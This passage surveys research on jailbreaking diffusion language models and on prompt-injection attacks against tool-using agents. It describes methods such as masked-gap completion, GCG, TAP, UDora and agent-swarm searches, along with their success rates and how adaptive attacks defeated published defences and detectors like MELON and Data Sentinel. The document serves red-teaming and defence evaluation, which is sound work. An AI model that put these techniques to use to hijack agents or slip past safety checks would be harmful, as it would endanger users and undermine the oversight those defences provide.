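Some attacks use a diffusion model's ability to fill gaps anywhere in a text. *The Devil Behind the Mask* (2026) introduced DIJA, which gives the model a text with masked gaps to complete. In *Harmful Responses Are Jailbreak Templates*, Gan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead gave the model a harmful answer written by another model, with most of the text masked. They tested this method, DIJA and GCG on HarmBench.

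| Model | No attack | GCG | DIJA | Masked harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 17.7% | 24.3% | 60.0% | 76.0% |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 16.7% | 28.3% | 58.8% | 76.5% |
| Dream | 0.0% | 6.7% | 60.5% | 76.5% |
| MMaDA | 29.0% | 38.5% | 47.3% | 61.3% |

Judged by GCG alone, Dream would have looked very safe. The MMaDA results are direct evidence that GCG was searching badly. On JailbreakBench requests, the success rate was 57% without an attack and 32% with GCG. An attacker can always leave the suffix out, so the worst-case success rate is at least 57%, far above what GCG measured.

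The 76.5% also needs careful interpretation, because the attacker already has a complete harmful answer before the target model receives anything. Gan and colleagues use a filter to mask any remaining openly harmful words, but the unmasked words still carry some of the answer's structure and content. The result shows that Dream will reconstruct a harmful answer, but it is weaker evidence of how much Dream would help someone who didn't already have one.

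Searching for better texts with gaps raises the success rate further. In *MaskForge*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a search that learns from earlier successes and reached an average success rate of 79.3% across five diffusion models and three sets of requests. Depending on the set, the average was 6.7 to 14.8 points above DIJA's. They argue that attacks with a few fixed templates underestimate the risk.

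### What the attacker can control

These attacks require different kinds of access to the model. GCG uses the model's weights to search for an attack, but the finished attack changes only the prompt. DIJA and Gan and colleagues' method also supply part of the reply. Yamabe and Sakuma's priming test and Singh's attack change the reply while the model is denoising it. The table compares results for LLaDA-1.5 on JailbreakBench.

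| Attack | Access | No attack | With attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, left-to-right decoding | Prompt, weights | 10% | 16% | He and colleagues |
| GCG, sampled masks | Prompt, weights | 1% | 12.5% | Yamabe and Sakuma |
| GCG | Prompt, weights | 5% | 21% | Gan and colleagues |
| GCG, first-step loss | Prompt, weights | 1% | 49.5% | Yamabe and Sakuma |
| Context nesting | Prompt only | 10% | 87% | He and colleagues |
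| DIJA | Prompt, part of the reply | 10% | 82% | He and colleagues |
| Masked harmful answer | Prompt, part of the reply | 5% | 81% | Gan and colleagues |
| Priming at step 8 | Reply during denoising | 1% | 62% | Yamabe and Sakuma |

Gan and colleagues used Llama Guard 4 as the judge, while the other two teams used GPT-4o. The rates without an attack range from 1% to 10%, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones are clear. Context nesting succeeds far more often than GCG with less access to the model, so a lack of access does not explain GCG's failure on LLaDA-1.5. Even a developer concerned only about prompts would have been wrong to take GCG's low scores there as evidence that the model was robust.

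The evidence on Dream is less clear. When Gan and colleagues tested it on HarmBench, attacks that changed only the prompt rarely succeeded: GCG had a success rate of 6.7%, PAIR 1.5%, and ReNeLLM, which rewrites and nests requests, 6.5%. He and colleagues reached 14% with context nesting. The high success rates on Dream come from attackers who can also supply or change part of the reply. Dream may therefore be fairly robust to harmful prompts, although Yamabe and Sakuma did not try their first-step loss on it.

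Gan and colleagues report that ReNeLLM succeeded on 74% of JailbreakBench requests with Dream, while He and colleagues report 11%. Most of the gap probably comes from the different judges the two studies used to decide which attacks succeeded. The replies themselves were probably about equally harmful, since GPT-4o gave them an average harmfulness score of 2.5 out of 5 in both studies. On HarmBench, where both teams used the benchmark's own classifier, the success rates were 6% and 6.5%.

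Researchers also disagree about what to call this access. He and colleagues class DIJA as white-box because it controls where the model may write. Ma and colleagues call both DIJA and their own attack black-box because neither needs weights or intermediate results. In practice, an attacker's access depends on the product. Anyone who runs an open model can change the reply at any step. On a closed service, the attacker needs a feature such as gap-filling or inline editing. Singh points out that Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, can show users the intermediate text as it denoises. Seeing that text gives an attacker more information, but does not by itself let them change it.

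### Defences against these attacks

Yamabe and Sakuma also trained models to return to refusing after harmful text has appeared in a partly finished reply. The training cut the success rate of GCG with the first-step loss from 58.0% to 11.3% on LLaDA, and from 49.5% to 15.0% on LLaDA-1.5. Results from attacks that don't use gradients show that the improvement is real but uneven. On LLaDA, the success rate of PAIR fell from 44.3% to 10.0%, and that of Crescendo, which escalates over several turns of conversation, fell from 81.3% to 45.0%. ReNeLLM's success rate fell only from 92.7% to 72.3%.

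The 11.3% figure may also understate what a gradient search could achieve. The first-step loss works partly because early compliant tokens influence the rest of the reply, and the training weakens that influence. An adaptive attack would need a new objective that also covers later steps.

How strong other defences look depends on the attack. *DiffuGuard* (2026) reports that its defence lowered the average success of six jailbreak methods on four diffusion models from 47.9% to 14.7%. A2D trains a model to end its reply as soon as harmful content appears, which reduces DIJA's success to almost zero. But when Singh changed the reply during denoising, his attack succeeded on 89.9% of requests with the A2D-trained LLaDA, compared with 76.1% on the original. He suggests that the original model's longer refusals left behind words that hindered the attack.

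Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, describe safety training as an energy barrier between refusals and harmful replies. An attack can either disguise the request before denoising begins or push the reply across the barrier partway through. They propose detecting attacks with three signals. The first compares the probabilities of refusal words and compliant words when every position is still masked. The other two measure how quickly the model's predictions change during denoising.

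The first signal separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones fairly well, scoring 0.86 to 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On attacks that supply part of the reply, including DIJA, it scored only 0.15 to 0.49, so the detector needs the other two signals. In stress tests of known attacks, every version that evaded all three signals also failed to produce harmful content.

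Bach and colleagues prove that crossing the barrier requires a minimum amount of change during denoising, which would make an attack hard to hide. But the proof applies only if the reply starts on the safe side. If a suffix already makes compliance more likely than refusal at the first step, the reply has no barrier to cross. Optimizing the first-step loss favors such suffixes. The first signal is also differentiable, so an attacker with the weights could optimize against it. The main tests of the detector included no gradient attack.

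## Experiments on tool-using agents

A diffusion model produces its whole reply inside one neural network, so attackers can use a relaxation to at least approximate a gradient through it. They can't do this through an agent's tool calls, because those run in ordinary software. They can still use gradients to influence what the agent writes, or search without gradients.

### Why a phrase is a poor target

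The attacker needs the agent to make the right tool call with the right arguments, and small error rates on each token compound. If a call takes 60 tokens and the agent gets each one right with 99% probability, the whole call is right only 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 55% of the time.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four settings (office work, Slack messaging, travel booking and banking) with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) counts 949 in a later version. In each case, a program checks what the agent did, not what it wrote. Debenedetti and colleagues chose a program over a language model because an injection that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too.

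The attacker's goals take from one to twenty steps. One requires the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The attack on GPT-4o never achieved this goal, although the agent often did one of the two things. Because an agent may complete only part of an attacker's task, WASP, a test for web agents, reports two success rates. According to *Meta-SecAlign*, one counts agents that turn to the attacker's task at any point, and the other counts only those that complete it. These rates can differ. For one goal in *MUZZLE* (2026), an automated attack on a web agent partly succeeded in all five runs but fully succeeded in none.

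The attacker also has to write the injection without knowing all the text that will surround it. When Debenedetti and colleagues used the wrong name for the user in the injection, the success rate on GPT-4o fell from 45.8% to 23.2%. GCG's strings can also fail because the same characters can split into different tokens in a new context. Hofer and colleagues rejected candidates whose tokens changed when converted to text and back, and allowed only printable characters that the formatting of tool results would not change.

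A search can make an agent much more likely to announce an action without helping it choose the right recipient, recover from an error message or take a second step. Even so, in a small comparison by Hofer and colleagues on the open model Qwen3-4B, GCG did better when it targeted the announcement (an ASR of about 13%) than when it targeted the exact tool call (5%).

### GCG against a language-model attacker

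In their main experiment, Hofer and colleagues compared GCG with TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which uses no gradients and needs only black-box access to the agent. In TAP, one language model writes candidate injections and another scores the agent's response to each. TAP keeps the best candidates, and the first model revises them.

The team chose five user tasks and four attacker goals from each AgentDojo setting, for 80 task pairs. They ran four independent searches per attack and tested each resulting injection six times, so each task pair got 24 test runs. They also tested universal versions of both attacks, which search for wording that works across many tasks. They trained these versions on 18 task pairs from three of the four settings.

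GCG placed 15 tokens before the attacker's instruction and 15 after it, and tried 256 candidates at each of 800 steps, or 204,800 in total. TAP's settings allowed only about a hundred candidates. Either GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini wrote these, and GPT-5-mini scored them.

| Attack | ASR on Qwen3-4B | ASR on GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single task | 23.0% | Below 1% (transferred) |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Below 1% (transferred) |
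| TAP, single task, GPT-5-mini as attacker | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP, single task, GPT-5 as attacker | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal, GPT-5-mini as attacker | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| TAP, universal, GPT-5 as attacker | 45.2% | 4.7% |

GCG was weaker than TAP, but it roughly doubled the average success rate. Without optimization, the attacker's instruction succeeded about 25% of the time in Slack, 20% in banking and almost never in the other two settings, for an average of about 11%.

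The GPT-5 figures for GCG come from injections optimized on open models, so they are weak evidence of how GPT-5 would resist a direct gradient search. In a separate test of injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, 25% to 36% of attempts succeeded on the larger Qwen3-32B, but fewer than 2% did on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

#### Random swaps instead of gradients

Hofer and colleagues also ran GCG with candidate tokens proposed at random instead of shortlisted by gradient, keeping everything else the same. On the Slack and office tasks, the random version had an ASR of about 33%, compared with 25% for the gradient version, and succeeded at least once on 67% of task pairs, compared with 50%. With only 40 task pairs, the difference may be due to chance, but the gradient gave no large advantage.

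The team attributes the result to a loss too irregular for local gradients to guide the search. GCG's poor estimates of the effects of token swaps could produce the same result. Both versions still selected candidates by the probability of the announcement, so this control tests the gradient but not the objective.

Where the tokens were placed mattered more than how GCG chose them. On the office tasks, the ASR was about 14% with tokens on both sides of the instruction and 3% with all 30 after it. A tester who used only the standard suffix could have concluded that Qwen3-4B was nearly robust on these tasks.

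#### A judge that passed almost everything

TAP's judge read only the agent's first response and gave credit for signs that the agent intended to follow the attacker. On Qwen3-4B, it passed every attack that worked, but only 52.3% of the attacks it passed had worked, and its overall accuracy was 53.1%. These figures imply that it passed about 98% of all attacks.

AgentDojo's own program determined the final results, so the judge's errors did not inflate the ASR. They probably lowered it, because TAP stopped searching once the judge's score was high enough and may have returned injections that did not work. The 45% ASR may therefore understate Qwen3-4B's vulnerability.

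The same errors give a rough idea of how often agents announce an action without completing it. Nearly half of the attacks that looked successful from the agent's first response did not change the environment as the attacker wanted.

#### The attacker model

When one injection had to work across many tasks, using GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini as the attacker raised universal TAP's ASR on Qwen3-4B from 10.7% to 45.2%. With GPT-5-mini, universal TAP did worse than universal GCG, so the advantage of gradient-free search depended on which model wrote the injections.

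Some searches failed because the attacking model did not carry out its task. With GPT-5-mini, about 47% of search outcomes were empty or refusals at first, and new instructions to the attacker and the judge reduced this to 23%. In some cases the attacker wrote an injection that warned the agent about the attack. A tester who looked only at the final ASR could have mistaken the attacker's refusals for robustness in the target.

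#### GPT-5 over repeated attempts

No attack had a success rate above 5% on GPT-5, but universal TAP succeeded at least once on 30% of task pairs within four attempts. An attempt must include all six test runs of an injection, because if each attempt were a single run, at most 4 × 4.7% ≈ 19% of pairs could have had a success.

Single-task TAP had almost the same ASR but succeeded on only about 14% of pairs. Based on these figures, it averaged about eight successes in 24 runs on each vulnerable pair, compared with about four for universal TAP. Single-task TAP therefore found fewer vulnerable pairs but exploited them more reliably. Universal TAP never succeeded on GPT-5 in the travel setting, which it had not trained on.

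GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of acting on the injection. AgentDojo counts this as a failed attack because nobody answers the question. In a real product, the user might then notice the attack or confirm the action.

### The agent's own reasoning as the target

Most agents write some reasoning before they call a tool, so they rarely begin with the phrase that GCG targets. Zhang, Yang and Li (2025), in *UDora*, instead built the target from what the agent actually writes. Their program collects the agent's current response and finds places where the name of the attacker's chosen tool would fit best. It then uses gradients to make that name more likely in those places:

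$$\sum_{i=1}^{q}p\big(t\mid x,s,z^{*}_{<j_i}\big)$$

Here t is the name of the tool, s is the string being optimized, and x is everything else the agent has read. z* is the agent's response with the name inserted at positions j₁ to j_q, and each term uses only the text before its position. The program collects a new response after each change to s, so the target matches the agent's current reasoning. The target is still a surrogate for a tool call, because an agent can mention a tool without calling it.

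The team tested two 8-billion-parameter open models on three benchmarks. InjecAgent plants instructions in tool results, WebShop plants a misleading product in search results, and AgentHarm gives the agent harmful requests from the user. On each benchmark, GCG and UDora ran for the same number of steps with the same number of candidates per step.

| Benchmark and model | GCG | UDora, best mode | UDora, any setting |
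|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, Llama 3.1 | 77% | 93% | 99% |
| InjecAgent, Ministral | 50% | 72% | 97% |
| WebShop, Llama 3.1 | 15% | 57% | 62% |
| WebShop, Ministral | 52% | 82% | 92% |
| AgentHarm, Llama 3.1 | 61% | 89% | 98% |
| AgentHarm, Ministral | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The last column overstates the improvement. UDora can optimize for the tool's name at several positions, either one after another or all at once, and the number of positions ranged from one to four. The column counts an attack as successful if it worked in any of these eight settings, while GCG had only one setting. On InjecAgent with Ministral, 25 of UDora's 47 points of advantage come from this counting rule. The middle column also slightly overstates the improvement, because it uses the best number of positions for each mode. But on InjecAgent with Llama 3.1, each of the four sequential settings beat GCG on its own,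 with success rates of 88% to 92%.

UDora had the same access to the models as GCG, so its advantage came mainly from a better objective, which required generating a new response at every step. Results on AgentHarm, the one benchmark where GCG did equally well, support this. Ministral tended to write the tool call there without reasoning first, so a fixed target matched its usual output. It also carried out 82% of the harmful requests without any attack, which left little room for either attack to raise the rate.

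These rates are not comparable with those from AgentDojo. On InjecAgent, Zhang and colleagues counted a success when the agent chose the attacker's tool, even if the goal required a second step. They also attacked an email agent based on GPT-4o, for which they used only the token probabilities that OpenAI's service returned. The agent disclosed private emails, so UDora's objective can work without gradients, but one demonstration is not enough to estimate a success rate.

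### Feedback from whole runs

A search can also use the full record of what the agent did in a failed run. The record shows whether the agent refused immediately or made three correct tool calls and then used the wrong file name, while the final score is zero in both cases.

*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) measured the value of this feedback directly. Its attacker, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, had three attempts at each of 384 test cases. The harmful instruction came from the user in some cases and from material the agent read in others. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded on cases the agent had at first refused.

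| What the attacker saw between attempts | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.2% | 45.7% | 37.6% |
| Its earlier attempts and the fact that they failed | 37.8% | 47.3% | 49.6% |
| Its earlier attempts and the agent's actions and responses | 45.6% | 52.2% | 55.8% |

The number of attempts and the attacking model stayed the same, so the gains came from feedback. The attacker gained from seeing its earlier failures, and gained five to eight points more when it also saw the agent's actions and responses.

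Changing the attacker made a bigger difference. With full feedback, the small model Qwen3-8B reached only 25.5% on GPT-5, but training it as an attacker raised this to 54.3%. Zhou and colleagues first had DeepSeek-R1 attack GPT-5-mini on 9,600 training cases, with up to three attempts each, and then trained Qwen3-8B further by reinforcement learning against GPT-5-mini. The stated budget of three attempts per case does not include this training. The improvement carried over to GPT-5 and o4-mini, so Qwen3-8B had not just memorized GPT-5-mini's weaknesses.

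#### Getting past refusals and getting the job done

*T-MAP* (2026) separates refusals from other failures. It tests harmful user requests in five environments with real tools: code execution, Slack, Gmail, a web browser and a file system. The attack is an evolutionary search that repeatedly modifies its most successful prompts. A language model analyzes why earlier runs succeeded or failed, and a running record tracks which tool calls have worked after which others. The search and each of the main baselines could generate 300 prompts per environment. The table gives average results on an agent based on GPT-5-mini.

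| Search method | Refused | Error or partial success | Goal fully achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent prompts | 63.1% | 26.9% | 10.0% |
| Refinement of each prompt from its own runs | 50.3% | 34.1% | 15.6% |
| Evolution without analysis of runs | 23.1% | 44.4% | 32.5% |
| T-MAP | 12.5% | 29.7% | 57.8% |

Ordinary evolution was good at getting past refusals, but the agent often failed to finish the task. In the web browser, ordinary evolution reduced refusals to 40.6%, but the agent fully achieved the goal in only 3.1% of cases. With T-MAP, the agent did so in 37.5% of cases, so the lower success rate was mostly due to a poor search.

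When T-MAP ran without its record of tool calls, errors rose from 11% to 20% and full success fell from 58% to 46%. Without its analysis of earlier runs, refusals rose from 12% to 16% and full success fell from 58% to 50%. Both parts therefore improved the feedback, but they also required extra language model calls that did not count toward the limit of 300 prompts.

The success rates may be too high, because the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote the attacks, selected the best ones and judged the final results. However, its ratings agreed fairly well with people's (a correlation of 0.83 on 96 runs).

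### Gains from greater access

Other attacks succeed more often partly because the attacker controls or knows more. In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) studied chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but do damage together, such as a series of routine clean-up steps that deletes the last copy of a file. They created 483 such cases and checked that the tool calls worked in the simulated environments. On GPT-4.1, the ASR was 87.4% after one message from the attacker and 93.4% after three.

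Li and colleagues tested the agent only on the last step of the chain. They wrote the earlier part of the conversation themselves, including the agent's apparent tool calls. They assumed that an agent would have made these earlier, harmless-looking calls, but did not check this with each target agent. Someone using an ordinary chat product usually can't write the agent's side of the conversation, so the reported rates may be higher than such an attacker could achieve.

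On 390 of the cases, STAC succeeded 95.1% of the time, compared with 72.8% for a single message with the same final goal and 61.5% for X-Teaming, an attack originally designed for chatbots. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage over single messages to STAC's ability to bypass safety mechanisms. But agents explicitly refused only 0.5% of the single messages, so refusals explain very few of those failures. The agent may have lacked the files or information that STAC's earlier steps would have provided. X-Teaming was at a different disadvantage, because the agent could take only one turn after each message, compared with up to ten under STAC.

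Knowing the agent's rules can also help an attacker. Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, tested customer-service agents that must refuse certain requests, such as cancelling a non-refundable flight. Their attack, CRAFT, reads the company's full policy and plans a conversation around it. It succeeded in 70.0% of airline trials, compared with 42.5% for a simulated customer who just asked and 35.0% for a well-known generic jailbreak. CRAFT had both better planning and knowledge of the policy, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. A real attacker could have the same knowledge if the policy is public.

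An evaluation can also give the attacker too much access. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) criticizes earlier work that let the attacker change an agent's environment at will, because a real attacker can usually write only in certain places, such as a web page or an incoming email. It is easier to give competing attacks equal budgets. *Learning to Inject* (2026), which trains a small language model to write injections for AgentDojo, allows its own attack 260 evaluations per task pair and gives competing optimization attacks an equivalent number.

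### Resistance, incompetence or a poor search

A low ASR on an agent can mean that the agent resists attacks, that it is not competent enough to do what the attacker wants, or that the search was poor. Splitting the ASR into three factors helps to tell these apart:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=r\cdot f\cdot c$$

Here r is the share of runs in which the agent reads the planted text, f is the share of those in which it adopts the attacker's goal, and c is the share of those in which it completes the goal. Suppose two agents always read the text. One adopts the goal in 60% of runs and completes it in 20% of those, while the other adopts it in 15% of runs and completes it in 80% of those. Both have an ASR of 12%. If the first agent became as competent as the second without becoming more resistant, its ASR would rise to 48%.

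A badly designed test can make the first factor low. In one WASP task, the user asks the agent to post a fixed comment on a software issue, and the planted text is in the issue's description. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that the agent can do this without reading the description. In its stronger version of the test, the comment depends on what the description says, so the agent has to read the description.

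Incompetence affects c, and several experiments show signs of it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even after the injection had worked. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, Gemma3-4B resisted GCG better than Qwen3-4B but was also worse at ordinary tasks. Under STAC, the small reasoning model Magistral had the lowest ASR after three messages, at 77.8%, but explicitly refused only 2.3% of the time. Li and colleagues attributed its lower ASR to a lack of ability.

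An attack can make an agent less competent. A jailbreak template reduced Ministral's rate of carrying out AgentHarm requests from 81.8% to 66.5%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the template made the model less likely to refuse but interfered with its reasoning, so the model failed to call the right tool.

AgentDojo can test whether an agent is able to carry out the attacker's goal by presenting that goal as an ordinary user request. If the agent fails even then, a failed injection is weak evidence that it resists attacks. Conversely, counting every failure on the user's task as a successful attack can overstate the attack's success. Nakash and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the agent takes the specific forbidden action, because an agent that fails to cancel a flight may also have failed to do what the attacker wanted.

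The software around the model can change all three factors. For example, removing tools the user's task didn't need cut GPT-4o's ASR on AgentDojo to 7.5% without making the model itself more resistant. *Harness Matters* (2026) notes that findings about web agents are often specific to particular agents, so a model's score in one product may not apply in another.

If the agent reads the text and is competent enough to achieve the goal, a low ASR means that the agent resisted the attack or that the search for attacks was poor. GPT-5's results probably reflect some of both. GPT-5 handles AgentDojo's ordinary tasks well, so incompetence doesn't explain its low ASR. TAP succeeded about ten times as often on Qwen3-4B, so the attack wasn't completely ineffective either. But using a better attacking model, GPT-5 itself, raised universal TAP's ASR on GPT-5 from 0.4% to 4.7%, and there is no sign that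 GPT-5 was the best possible attacker. The 4.7% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5 resisted TAP better than Qwen3-4B did, but weak evidence of how it would fare against a stronger attack.

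## Adaptive attackers and human red teams

One way to check a null result is to run a stronger attack on the same target. The 2018 and 2020 audits did this for image classifiers, and Nasr and colleagues did it for language models in October 2025. They attacked twelve published defences. Most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

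### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Each attack was a loop of proposing text, scoring it, keeping the best and trying again. The attacks differed mainly in who or what proposed the text.

- The gradient attack was ordinary GCG.
- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training wrote an attempt, saw the target's response and a score, and revised its text over five rounds. The program ran 32 such sessions per test case and updated the attacker's weights from the scores, so the attacker came to specialize in one defence.
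- In the search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro rewrote promising earlier attempts, guided by the target's output and a second model's score from 1 to 10. It had up to 800 attempts per case.
- The human attack was an online competition with over 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence with the attack they thought most likely to work, so their study can't rank the attacks. They used GCG on one defence, reinforcement learning on four, and both search and human red-teamers on the other eight.

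Three of the defences add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. The third, RPO, adds a defensive passage optimized against known jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, and GCG succeeded 96% of the time.

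Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Meta-SecAlign teaches a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data, and the attack success rate against it rose from 2% under the fixed attack to 96% under search. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, an earlier defence of the same kind. They also reached 100% against circuit breakers on HarmBench, where earlier GCG tests had reached only 2% or 3% with a single reply. The judges and budgets differed, but a gap that large means the low scores mostly reflected a weak attack.

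Four defences put a separate detector in front of or behind the model. With Gemini-2.5 Pro as the model, the search attack had a success rate of at least 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. The attacker had access to the detector's confidence score, which helped it adjust its attacks.

The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the untrusted text. The reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it every time, and the target then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy. At first, every attempt scored badly. Partway through training, a few attempts partly worked, and the attacker then improved quickly. A tester who had stopped early would have reported that the attack didn't work.

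MELON, a defense against prompt injection, runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls in both runs. A search attack that used no information about MELON's design had a 76% success rate. With full knowledge of the design, the attacker found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

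### What the fixed attacks had measured

The detailed AgentDojo results show why the original tests were misleading. The table gives success rates on 80 task pairs for two of the models tested. The fixed attack uses the same template every time.

| Defence | Gemini-2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini-2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
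| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack always failed on GPT-5 Mini without a defence, so any defence added to that model would have appeared to work perfectly. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new injections for each defence, found the same problem with Claude Haiku 4.5, where the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time without a defence.

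The table also shows a limit to the headline result. Spotlighting was nearly useless on Gemini, but on GPT-5 Mini search succeeded 28 percentage points less often with it than without it, a gap too large to attribute to chance in the choice of tasks. Nasr and colleagues expect that a bigger budget, such as several parallel searches per task, would break GPT-5 Mini too. They ran only one search per task, and results varied a lot between runs.

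PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary AgentDojo tasks with it, compared with 74% without it. A detector that blocks a lot of harmless text will also block some attacks.

### Why Nasr and colleagues distrust gradients

Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable, even though GCG reached 96% in their only test of it. They say that changes in wording have unpredictable effects, and that an attack using continuous vectors may stop working when it converts them back into real tokens. Gradient attacks are also slow and need a lot of tuning, so a low score may reflect the attack's settings rather than the defence.

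The study shows that evaluators had better options than GCG. The successful injections it includes are readable text, such as an invented company policy that makes the attacker's task look like a step in the user's. GCG's token swaps are unlikely to produce a coherent paragraph like that. However, nobody tried GCG on the other eleven defences, so the study does not show that it would have failed against them.

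Automated scoring caused problems for the other attacks too. Against StruQ, the reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the successful attacks by hand.

### People and programs on the same targets

People and the search attack both attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 attempts. This comparison favors the human attackers because their figure combines the efforts of up to several hundred people per scenario, while the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. Much of the human advantage may therefore have come from having many attackers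 with different ideas.

Success rates per submission are a poor guide to how well the defences worked. On one Slack task, people succeeded in 9.3% of submissions against Gemini-2.5 Flash alone and 23.8% against the same model with PromptGuard. A detector is unlikely to make a model that much easier to hijack, so the difference probably comes from who attempted each challenge and how often they resubmitted something that worked. On one travel task, the rate against GPT-5 rounded to zero with or without a detector.

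### Two public competitions

Larger competitions have tested agents without added defences. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long one in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and every model eventually failed on every type of targeted behaviour. Planted instructions succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for direct requests from the user.

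The organizers then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. One attempt caused a violation in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. Ten attempts raised the rate to nearly 100% for most models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second competition, devoted to planted instructions. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

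Human attackers broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios, although only 0.5% of their attempts succeeded. The success rate per attempt is low because it includes every failed exploratory attempt, whereas a scenario counts as broken if anyone in a determined group finds an attack that works. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts on every model, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas, although some of them were probably reusing wording that had already worked.

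Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single message, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would usually know less. But a more skilled attacker with the same information could do better, so the rates are not an upper bound for that threat model.

#### Which attacks transfer

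The 44 Opus attacks that the organizers kept for replay worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. The 2025 competition showed a similar pattern. In a talk about it, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou put overall transfer at 15% to 50%, depending on the model. By contrast, GCG injections optimized on small open models had worked less than 1% of the time on GPT-5.

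Because of this asymmetry, if old attacks come mostly from weaker models, their success rate against a robust new model will be near zero whether or not new attacks would break that model. Most of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues replayed came from less robust models.

### Attackers that improve with each new model

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fewer than 1% of the attacks from that competition succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is only weak evidence that human red teaming was reaching its limit by autumn 2026, because the attacks were replayed, and people starting afresh on the new models might do better.

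Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried a stronger automated attacker instead. Sixteen copies of a model, in eight teams, searched for an injection together, sharing notes and seeing each other's best attempts. Each copy could test 20 candidates per scenario, for a total of 320. The goal in each of 100 scenarios was a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's task, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a conversation about tutoring. Using a harmless goal tests whether a model obeys planted instructions at all, separately from whether it recognizes harm.

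The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. The columns give the attacking model and the number of attempts.

| Target | 3.6 Flash, 150 | 3.8 Flash, 150 | 4 Argon, 150 | 4 Argon, 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24% | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |

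The Flash attackers did not succeed against Gemini 4 Argon in any of 100 scenarios. A standard 95% confidence interval would put their true success rate below about 3%, but that interval applies only to the attackers used. When Argon itself was the attacker, with the same number of attempts, the success rate was 13%, and it rose to 34% with twice as many attempts.

An attacker's success also depends on what it has learned from earlier attacks, which the number of attempts doesn't measure. The Argon attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 65% of scenarios when it started each one with no record of earlier successes. When it could save successful strategies and reuse them in later scenarios, it succeeded in 95%. It had 150 attempts per scenario in both cases.

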